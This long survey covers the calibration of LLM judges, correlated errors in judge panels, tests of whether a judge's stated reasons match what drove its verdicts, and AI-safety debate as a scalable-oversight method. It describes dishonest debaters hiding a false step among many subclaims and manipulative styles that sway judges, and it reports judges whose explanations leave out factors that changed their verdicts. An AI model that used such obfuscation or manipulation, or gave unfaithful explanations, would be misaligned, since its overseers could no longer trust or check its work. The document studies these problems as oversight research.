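| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Forecast corrected | Mean of ten | Apparently a single forecast |
| Questions from | July 2024 | May to July 2026 |
| Brier score before | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

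Yuan and colleagues describe their input as an ensemble mean, but they report 0.1517 as the score for single forecasts. Their mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1417 without correction.

This difference could explain the results, because averaging noisy probabilities pulls them towards 50%. Suppose the right answer is 88%, and random errors lead half the agents to estimate 50% and the other half 98%. Their mean is 74%, and a slope of √3 raises it to 86%, close to the right answer. Applying the same slope to single forecasts leaves the 50% unchanged and moves the 98% to 99.9%, further from the right answer.

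Alur and colleagues attribute the hedging to the models themselves and think it probably results from training on human feedback. In one case, o3 worked out that a swimming record had about a 0.13% chance of falling in any week. It then lowered its probability that the record would stand for the coming month from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely events. But the best slope for the human experts on the same benchmark was 1.72, almost the same as √3. Their forecasts were medians across many people, so combining forecasts may explain much of the hedging by both the models and the experts.

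The models and questions also differed. Newer models may hedge less, and harder questions put more forecasts on the wrong side of 50%. Either difference could make extremizing less helpful, because a slope of √3 turns 70% into 81%, which improves the expected Brier score only if more than about 76% of the claims given 70% are true. Yuan and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that its score would penalise overconfidence. If this made the model hedge more, extremizing should have helped, so the prompt explains the result only if it made the model well calibrated before extremizing.

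The score worsened by only 0.0025, which could also be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues' significance tests compare Platt scaling with their own method, not with the uncorrected forecasts. They also don't report the result of applying √3 to their mean of ten, which would be the most useful test of the averaging explanation.

A judge of opposed analyses should not use a slope of √3 by default. Landesberg's judge was overconfident when it compared answers. In the top bin, its stated confidence averaged 88% but the true rate was 76%, so correcting it requires a slope below 1. A slope fitted to other data may not transfer either. When Alur and colleagues fitted theirs to a different set of forecasting questions, the score was 0.1104, better than with no correction but worse than with √3.

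### Panels and effective votes

A panel of judges seems to offer another measure of confidence, since nine votes out of nine look like strong evidence. But the votes are weaker evidence if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the average error of k judges varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

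Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9/4.52, or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On RewardBench, the nine models counted as 2.0 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Kohli also gave them 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. On these pairs, the correlation was 0.391, which is equivalent to 2.18 effective votes.

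The panel was right on 72.0% of these pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On some of these pairs, the models may have had a defensible reading that most people didn't share. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error patterns, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

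Newer models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
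| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All six and the five open models, one prompt each | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between the Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models added effective votes, but the three strongest models were still more accurate than the panel of eleven. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three strongest. Effective votes measure how much the judges' errors overlap and do not predict which panel will be most accurate.

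The problem could be worse for opposed analyses, because every judge reads the same two advocates' arguments. If both advocates overlook a recall at the factory, nine judges will probably overlook it too. A developer should measure how often unanimous and split panels have been right in past cases, and use those figures as the panel's confidence.

### How many labelled cases calibration needs

Checking each confidence level separately takes many cases with known outcomes. A developer needs about 80 claims that the judge rated 70% likely to estimate, within 10 percentage points, how often such claims are true. Checking ten levels therefore takes several hundred cases.

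Platt scaling needs fewer past claims because it estimates only two numbers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge has assigned each of 100 past claims a probability of either 20% or 80%. The fitted slope will usually fall between about 0.65 and 1.35, so the developer could rule out a slope of √3 but couldn't distinguish a slope of 1 from one of 1.2. A firm with 30 past drug applications would usually do better to leave the judge's probabilities unchanged or apply only part of the fitted correction.

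Panels need more labels if the developer wants to learn what each combination of votes means. Seven judges voting yes or no can produce 128 patterns, and 2,187 if they can also answer "inconclusive". Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared a table of all such patterns with simpler methods, such as a weighted sum of the votes. For M patterns, K judges and n labels, they estimate that the errors from limited data grow roughly as follows:

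- table of patterns: (M log M) / n
- weighted sum: √(K/n)

With 128 patterns, seven judges and 1,000 labels, these come to 0.62 and 0.08. Both leave out constants, so they show only how quickly each method's need for labels grows.

In tests on four real datasets with different numbers of labels, the simpler methods had lower error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table can still do better when the right answer depends on how the judges' votes combine. Zhu and colleagues built artificial data of this kind with six judges, and the table's mean squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered every pattern.

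Zhu and colleagues also use three separate sets of labels, one to choose the judges, one to fit the correction and one to decide which method to deploy. If a developer uses the same cases for all three, the chosen panel will look better than it is. Splitting 300 labelled cases this way may leave only 100 to fit the correction.

### When the judge should abstain

A judge can abstain on uncertain cases and pass them to a person or a more expensive system. This depends more on discrimination than on calibration, because the judge has to identify which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong.

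If Kohli's panel had answered only when all nine judges agreed, it would have decided 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs with 90.9% accuracy. People would have had to decide the other 681, on which the panel's majority vote was right about 63% of the time. Any judge can raise its accuracy by refusing difficult cases, so a developer should report the share of cases answered alongside the accuracy.

A judge's stated uncertainty can help identify which prompts need a better assessment, even when it is poorly calibrated. Landesberg asked a judge for a score and a range that should contain the correct score 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 74% of the time. Still, the expected gain from a better assessment was 3.6 times as large for the fifth of prompts with the widest ranges as for the fifth with the narrowest. Across individual prompts, range width correlated only weakly with expected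 gain (about 0.26). The gap between the two best scores didn't help, because the judge gave coarse scores and the top two tied 99% of the time.

Before deferring a case, the judge should also consider whether a further check could help. A fixed rule such as "abstain between 40% and 60%" would defer a drug case at 48% even if nobody could inspect the factory before the firm had to decide. A judge that defers should still report its probability and the disputed fact.

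### Calibration without known outcomes

Some questions take years to settle, and a developer may need to assess the judge sooner. A program can check whether the judge's answers obey the rules of probability, as Filbry and colleagues did. The judge's probabilities for a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%. Its probability of approval by the end of next year must be at least as high as its probability of approval by the end of this year.

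Yuan and colleagues ran checks like these on GPT-5.1's forecasts. Its probabilities for a claim and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (root-mean-square). Averaging ten forecasts reduced this error to about 11 points. Extremizing, which pushes probabilities away from 50%, made the squared error 61% larger. For example, multiplying the log-odds by √3 turns inconsistent answers of 60% and 50% into 67% and 50%, which raises their total from 110% to 117%.

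Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile a group of related forecasts, the results were perfectly consistent but the Brier score was 4% worse. Their trained model, which also read the reasoning behind each forecast, improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed most of the inconsistencies. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. A judge that gave 50% to every claim and its opposite would always pass a test that the two probabilities add up to 100%, so these checks can only reveal that a judge is bad.

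Other questions, such as whether a contract term is reasonable, have no later outcome to check the judge's answer against. For these, the developer has to define what the judge's confidence refers to. A confidence of 70% could mean that 70% of qualified reviewers would agree with the judge's answer, which the developer can test by asking enough of them. The hundred labels per item in Kohli's data would allow such a test. Two reviewers would not be enough, as the poor agreement between the two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study suggests.

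The judge may also rely on factual claims that do have answers, such as whether the supplier gave 30 days' notice. A developer can calibrate the judge on these claims and report its confidence in them separately from its view of what is reasonable.

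## Testing whether the stated weights produced the verdict

A judge's probability can be well calibrated while its explanation of that probability is false. Suppose the judge in the drug example returns 26% and writes that the factory defects decided the verdict. If a developer deletes every mention of the defects and the judge still returns 26%, something else produced the verdict. The stated weights are a claim about the judge's behaviour, which a developer can test by editing the evidence and running the judge again.

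### Ratings and influence

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, compared how models rated evidence with how it affected their answers. To build their dataset, ConflictingQA, they had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. They took the most relevant passage from each page and kept it only if two models agreed on which answer it supported.

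In each trial, a model read one passage arguing for yes and one arguing for no, then answered the question using only those texts. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model's answer matched the passage's position. Wan and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and counted a passage only if it had been paired with at least five opposing passages.

Models also rated each passage in isolation, from one to five, and the ratings barely tracked the win rates. This may be partly because the prompt asked how credible the source was but left out the question, which a credible page may not settle. Still, developers can't use such ratings to measure a passage's influence.

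Wan and colleagues then edited the passages and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding a sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone had a neutral or negative effect. The models included Llama 2 and an early GPT-4, so the results may not hold for current judges, but later studies use the same basic method.

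### What later tests found

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures how faithful a model's explanations are by correlating two numbers calculated for each fact in a question. The fact's causal effect is how far the model's answers shift when another model edits the question to change or remove that fact. Its implied effect is how often the explanations cite the fact as a reason.

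On 30 medical exam questions, this correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the intervals were too wide to rank the models. In one question about the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any fact (0.32).

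Some mismatches between stated and estimated weights are near ties, in which two attributes influenced the choice almost equally. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had small recent models such as GPT-5-mini choose between two options, for example two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes. They fitted a regression to each model's choices to estimate how much each attribute influenced them. The attribute that the model named as most important matched the most influential one in the regression 61.0% of the time. The mismatch rate was 42.0% when the two largest contributions were close and 11.0% when they were far apart.

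Freedman and Toni also tested whether the regression or the model's own explanation better identified what drove the choice. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the attribute the regression identified changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the attribute the model named changed it 36.0% of the time.

A judge's explanations are least reliable about influences it should ignore. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, labelled one of two answers as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, where a recent date can be a fair reason to trust an answer, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, where the date is a poor reason to prefer an answer, it changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points. Neither model ever mentioned the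 dates in its reasons. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already reported the same omission.

A judge can also claim to rely on a factor it hardly uses. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, found that in 56.8% of cases Claude reported relying heavily on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Weights fitted to the models' decisions showed that the models relied on this factor less than did the organisation whose decisions served as the benchmark.

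The best evidence that models can report their weights accurately comes from *Self-Interpretability* by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for five attributes of, say, a flat. The training data didn't include the weights. When the models were later asked for them, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights fitted to their choices. Training on correct reports for half of the people raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. A judge is a harder case because it needs new weights for every question, while each imaginary person's weights stayed fixed across choices.

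Asking another model to assess the judge's reasons can't replace a test. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models assessed explanations of denied requests and rated 84% to 89% of them at least 4 out of 5 for correct reasons. The ratings distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones only 54% to 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. One of the models did much better when asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request allowed. For a judge agent, the developer can make that change and check whether the verdict changes.

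### Seven edits to one case

The table shows seven edits to the drug example. The expected probabilities assume that the judge stated the ratios in the ledger. If a judge stated different ratios, the developer should recalculate the probabilities from those.

| Edit | Expected probability | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the factory defects, which the judge ranks first | 73% | The defects have a different weight from the stated one |
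| Delete management's confidence, which it ranks last | 24% | The judge relies on an item it dismisses |
| Reverse the defects, so that an inspector finds none | 81% | The judge reacts to the topic more than the finding |
| Repeat the defects under a new source's name | 26% | The judge counts one inspection twice |
| Swap the positions of the two sides | 26% | Order affects the verdict |
| Rewrite one side's style and keep its facts | 26% | Style affects the verdict |
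| Add a vivid irrelevant fact, such as the founder weeping at a press conference | 26% | Vividness affects the verdict |

The first three edits test the weights the judge states, and the other four test for influences it leaves out. A developer should also include a control edit, as Wan and colleagues did, because any change of wording can shift a verdict slightly.

Reversing a piece of evidence is a stricter test than deleting it. Kim and colleagues found that models handle conflicting evidence less well than supporting evidence, so a judge might pass the deletion test and fail the reversal test.

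When repeating an item, the developer should make clear that both reports describe the same inspection. Otherwise the judge could reasonably treat the second report as confirmation of the first. A judge that counts the defects twice in full will return 4%.

The developer should watch the probability here as well as the verdict. *CUE-R* (2026) tested the effect of removing, replacing or duplicating one retrieved item at a time. Removing or replacing an item made answers much less accurate. Duplicating one affected accuracy less, but still changed how well the model's confidence matched its answers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that repeated paraphrases can sway answers on controversial questions, though larger models were swayed less. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) points out that neither study separated the effect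 of repetition from the effect of what the model had learned in training. Using an invented company avoids this problem, because the judge's training data can't include anything about it.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) indicates how large the effect of the style edit might be. The study gave five small open models two summaries with the same content, one of which had been padded or made to sound more assertive. This moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the altered summary. The shift grew to 8% to 14% when the judge was told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.

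The shift fell to 2% or less when the judge had to write notes with quotations first and then score the summaries using only those notes, which it could not change. However, judges using this method called most pairs a tie before any alteration. The summaries had the same content, so a method that encourages ties was bound to do well. It may help less when one side has better evidence.

### Scoring the stated weights

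Suppose a judge returns 30% on the full evidence and divides 100 points of weight among four groups of items. The developer deletes each group in turn and measures the change in the judge's log odds. A simple score is the rank correlation between the stated weights and these changes.

| Group | Stated weight | Probability without it | Change in log odds | Stated rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
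| Factory defects | 50 | 45% | +0.65 | 1 | 2 |
| Trial result and news report | 30 | 11% | −1.24 | 2 | 1 |
| Rival's delay | 15 | 33% | +0.14 | 3 | 4 |
| Management's confidence | 5 | 22% | −0.42 | 4 | 3 |

The measured ranks ignore the signs, which the developer should check separately. Here they are all correct, since deleting evidence for approval lowers the probability and deleting evidence against raises it. With n groups and a difference d between the two ranks of each group, Spearman's rank correlation is:

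ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Each rank is off by one, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. With four groups, a random ranking scores 0.6 or more about 21% of the time and gets a perfect score about 4% of the time. A developer therefore has to average the score over many cases before concluding anything about a judge.

The score also doesn't reflect the size of the errors. This judge gave the defects half the weight, but they produced about a quarter of the total change. If the judge states likelihood ratios, the developer can compare each directly with the measured change. A stated ratio of 1/8 should change the log odds by 2.08, and a change of 0.65 corresponds to a ratio of only about 1/1.9.

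The judge was still right about the decision, because deleting the defects takes the probability above the firm's 40% threshold and deleting the trial does not. The developer should therefore specify in the prompt whether the weights refer to the judge's belief or to the decision. Otherwise, the developer may mark a correct answer as wrong.

If a judge gives reasons without numbers, the developer can run it many times and use how often it cites each item as that item's stated weight. Matton and colleagues use this method.

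### Items that hide each other

Researchers call the general problem context attribution, which means scoring each part of a prompt by how much it contributed to the response. The leave-one-out method does this by deleting one part at a time and measuring how the output changes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates leave-one-out scores with provable guarantees, tested on a model with about a billion parameters. The scores can be based on the change in the probability of the model's exact response. For a judge, the log odds of the verdict are more useful, because the wording of a response can become less likely even when the verdict stays the same.

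Leave-one-out fails when items repeat each other, as the trial result and the news report do. The Shapley value, from game theory, handles this better. An item's Shapley value is the change in log odds when it is added to the file, averaged over every order in which the items could be added to an empty file. The trial result comes before the news report in half of the orders and adds 1.10. In the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.55, as is the report's. The other items keep their ledger values, and the total is still −1.07.

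Deletion also misleads when items interact. Suppose management's confidence has a ratio of 1.1 by itself but 2 when the evidence also includes the defects, because confident managers probably have a repair plan. Together the two items contribute −1.39. Deleting them one at a time gives +0.69 for the confidence and −1.48 for the defects, a total of only −0.79, because each deletion also removes the interaction and the total therefore counts it twice. Their Shapley values are +0.39 and −1.78, which add up to −1.39.

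Items from the same source still need to be grouped when using Shapley values. If five news reports described the trial, each of the six items would get 0.18, the same size as the rival's delay, and the best evidence for approval would look trivial. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats this low value for repeated documents as an advantage because it rewards people for producing something new. A developer who wants to know what drove a verdict should instead calculate one value for the whole group.

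The other obstacle is the number of times the judge must be run. Five items have 32 possible subsets, but 20 items have more than a million, and the judge may have to read each subset several times. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds the full calculation feasible only for a small number of documents. Four groups of items have 16 subsets, which is manageable. For larger files, the developer can sample some of the orders, or delete single groups first and then test pairs of groups that seem related.

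### Edited text and repeated runs

Deleting an item cleanly is difficult because other text may refer to it. If the developer cuts the defects from one analysis but leaves the other advocate's reply to them, the judge can still infer that there were defects. The developer has to edit both analyses, the rebuttals and the shared file, then restart the judge without its earlier reasoning. Even then, the case against approval may look suspiciously weak if it mentions only a rival's delay, and the judge could treat that weakness as evidence.

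One check is to remove the item in two ways and compare the results. Freedman and Toni tried both hiding an attribute and setting it to "medium" for both options. When they set the attribute that the regression identified as the driver to "medium", 59.6% of choices changed, almost the same as when they hid it. In the drug example, the developer could replace the defects with a statement that the inspector has not yet reported. If the two edits give very different results, the wording is probably responsible for some of the change. Another model can write the edits, but a person should read a sample, since Matton and colleagues found occasional errors in theirs.

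The same prompt can also produce different probabilities on different runs. If the judge's log odds vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n). That is 0.22 for ten runs, 0.10 for 50 and 0.05 for 200. Ten runs are enough to detect the defects' expected effect of 2.08, but detecting the expected effect of management's confidence, which is 0.10, would take about 200.

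In the scoring example, ten runs per version were too few to reliably rank the rival's delay against management's confidence. If those two swapped places, ρ would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses per question and also pooled information across questions, which gives steadier estimates from the same number of responses. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer reduces variation between runs but doesn't show whether slightly different wording would change the verdict. It's better to use some of the runs to test different wordings of each edit.

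### When a formula computes the verdict

In a ledger or an argument graph, a program calculates the verdict from the weights, so the weights did produce it. Deleting the row for the defects changes the log odds by exactly 2.08. How the model chose 5% and 40% for that row is still uncertain. It may have based them on the evidence, reacted to a fluent paragraph, or picked them to fit a conclusion it had already reached.

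Freedman and Toni tested a simple design of this kind. A model scored each attribute in a fresh prompt, and a program added up the scores for each option. When the prompt order changed or the model ran again, the calculated choices agreed 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the model's direct choices. But the highest-scoring attribute matched the regression's driver of the direct choices only 61.3% of the time, no better than when the model simply named a driver. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how the same model decides without the formula, although this doesn't make the calculated verdicts wrong.

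The developer can still use the seven edits here by applying them to the weights. Rewriting the paragraph about the defects in a duller style should leave the two probabilities at 5% and 40%. If either changes, the developer knows which row is at fault, which is much harder to tell from a prose verdict. Testing a row also takes little compute when the model sees only one item at a time.

The developer of a judge that decides in prose can run the deletion test before showing anyone the reasons. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes a system that states each decision as "because" some considerations and "despite" others, and uses a verifier to check that those considerations have a causal basis in the text. A judge of opposed analyses could use the same form and show the measured change in log odds beside each item. Where the stated and measured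 weights differ, the firm should use the measured ones to decide which facts to check.

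## Judging advocates who know more than the judge

Editing the evidence and rerunning the judge works only if the developer understands the evidence. A developer who can't follow an advocate's mathematical proof can't reverse one step of it and predict how the verdict should change. People face the same problem when they try to supervise an AI system more capable than they are, and some AI safety researchers have proposed using opposed advocates to solve it.

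### Debate and the obfuscated-arguments problem

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question while a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. The verdict serves as a reward for training the systems. If honest answers win more often, training should make the systems more honest, even on questions the judge couldn't have answered alone.

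The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false case must contain a mistake, and the opponent only has to point to it. Suppose the advocate for approval in the drug example claims that 400 pages of factory records show no defects. If the opponent cites a defect on page 212, the judge can check by reading that one page.

An opponent may know that a case is false without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a claim into many subclaims, only one of them false, so that neither side can feasibly work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

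A standard example is a debate over whether a large number is prime. A computer can quickly establish that a number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime and offer a thousand subclaims, each stating that it has no factor in a certain range. The honest debater knows that the claim is false, but finding the false subclaim means factoring the number, which could take longer than anyone has. If exactly one subclaim is false and the honest debater has to challenge one at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one.

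Prover-estimator debate gives the honest side an easier task. One debater, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of picking out the false one. In the example, it could give every subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true. The method relies on the prover also being unable to tell which subclaim is false, so the prover can't exploit the one probability that is badly wrong. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of subclaims, or one in a million for a thousand subclaims. This result is theoretical, and none of the experiments below tested it.

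### What the judge can see and check

Early experiments gave mixed results on whether debate helps judges. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that it helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the passage a question was about. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that when the passage is hidden, some of the gain may come from debaters quoting text the judge hasn't seen rather than from better checking.

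Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and abstract logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem. A strong model proposed an answer, the same model in the role of critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In a comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones.

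The critic raised the score by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, although one of these gains fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. In those pairings, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer far less often when a critic was present.

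Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both problems before setting up a debate. The developer can also leave out the rebuttals to save some computation, since removing them made no measurable difference.

### People with strong prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19 claims, about which many people already have firm opinions. The judges, selected from 650 candidates, were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. They debated for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either of them. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single GPT-4o advisor argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Judges gave an answer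 and a confidence rating before and after each session, and there were 448 sessions of each type.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made a similar comparison using little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and each person judged only one session. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

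| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, judges were right 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after hearing a single advisor. The difference was largest among judges with mainstream views, mainly because the single advisor talked many of them out of correct answers. These judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of their single-advisor sessions and 8.6% of their debates.

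Among skeptics, debate led by only 4.7 points. Rahman and colleagues report a p-value of 0.2 for this difference in the text but below 0.01 in a figure caption. With about 220 sessions of each type, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, so 0.2 is far more plausible.

Debate also improved the judges' calibration, but it still wasn't good. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, so people who heard one advisor would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

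The improvement that Carro and colleagues found was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges started well below 50%. If they had forgotten everything and guessed, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. Judges gave 53 correct answers out of 92 after a debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

The best human result came from groups that voted without discussion, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people discussed the debate with each other, the discussion itself did not improve their accuracy.

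### Language models as judges of debates

Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge the COVID-19 debates. Models given a persona, which included a person's demographic profile and beliefs about COVID-19, were right 78.5% of the time. Models without one scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges. The models may have read about these claims in training, so it's unclear whether personas would help with questions that are new to the models.

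In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had more opportunities to mislead them than to help them.

In other tests, Carro and colleagues told half of the model judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4, when given such a belief, was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. The model may have been playing the role it was given, so this is weak evidence about how it would treat a mistaken belief of its own.

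Discussion between models also spread mistakes. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models that didn't have to agree, a lone correct judge gave up its answer more often than a lone incorrect one. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

### Persuasive style and misplaced confidence

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style could sway human judges when the evidence stayed much the same. The study used 68 debates based on four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Four debates were unaltered. In the other 64, one side used a manipulative technique: returning repeatedly to its opening point, arguing with a logical fallacy, adding jargon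 or writing at greater length. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so that technique changed more than style.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story. The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

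Results differed between the two speakers, which the average doesn't show. The first speaker won 71% of verdicts in the unaltered debates and 67% when it used a manipulative technique, so manipulation gave it no visible advantage. When the second speaker used a manipulative technique, the first speaker's share fell to 50%.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. However, each story had only one speaking order, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across stories, so some of the gap could be because the stories where that side spoke second were harder.

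Liu and colleagues found no meaningful difference in accuracy between judges' confidence levels. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, but judges as a whole were right only about 52% of the time, so high confidence wasn't a sign that a judge was wrong.

Recognising the manipulation only partly protected people from it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no more accurate about the culprit. People who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This gap came mainly from a story about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks in a carpet revealed the thief. In another story, people who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than the others.

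### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate is better than a single advisor, Carro and colleagues tested whether it improves on a person's first answer, and Liu and colleagues tested whether a manipulative debater does better than an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues had no group that judged the case without a debate, so their results can't show whether debate helps overall. Debate could be better than a single advisor and still favour the more manipulative side.

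Liu and colleagues also made the judges' task harder. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and moved none of them away. The participants couldn't question the debaters, and because the crimes were fictional, they couldn't draw on anything they already knew. In the COVID-19 study, judges could ask questions, debaters cited sources, and the judges were right 63% of the time before the debate.

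This may also explain why judges' confidence predicted their accuracy in Carro and colleagues' study. After a debate, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Some of them may have known enough science to recognise a good argument, which would raise both their confidence and their accuracy. In a fictional mystery, a judge's confidence can come only from how convincing the debaters sound. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

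A developer checking a judge's confidence against past cases should use cases with matching advocates and opportunities to question them, as well as the same prompt and model.

### Letting the advocates agree

In a debate, each advocate must keep defending its answer even after the other side has shown that the answer is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets advocates change their minds. Two models that disagree read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

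In the drug example, the advocates might quickly agree that the news report describes the same trial, and dispute only how serious the factory defects are. The judge would then have one question to examine instead of five items.

Jiang and colleagues present a theorem that this works better than debate when the judge is weak. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the right side when the advocates still disagree. Ignoring small errors:

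- accuracy with debate ≈ q
- accuracy with collaboration ≈ P(both advocates end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

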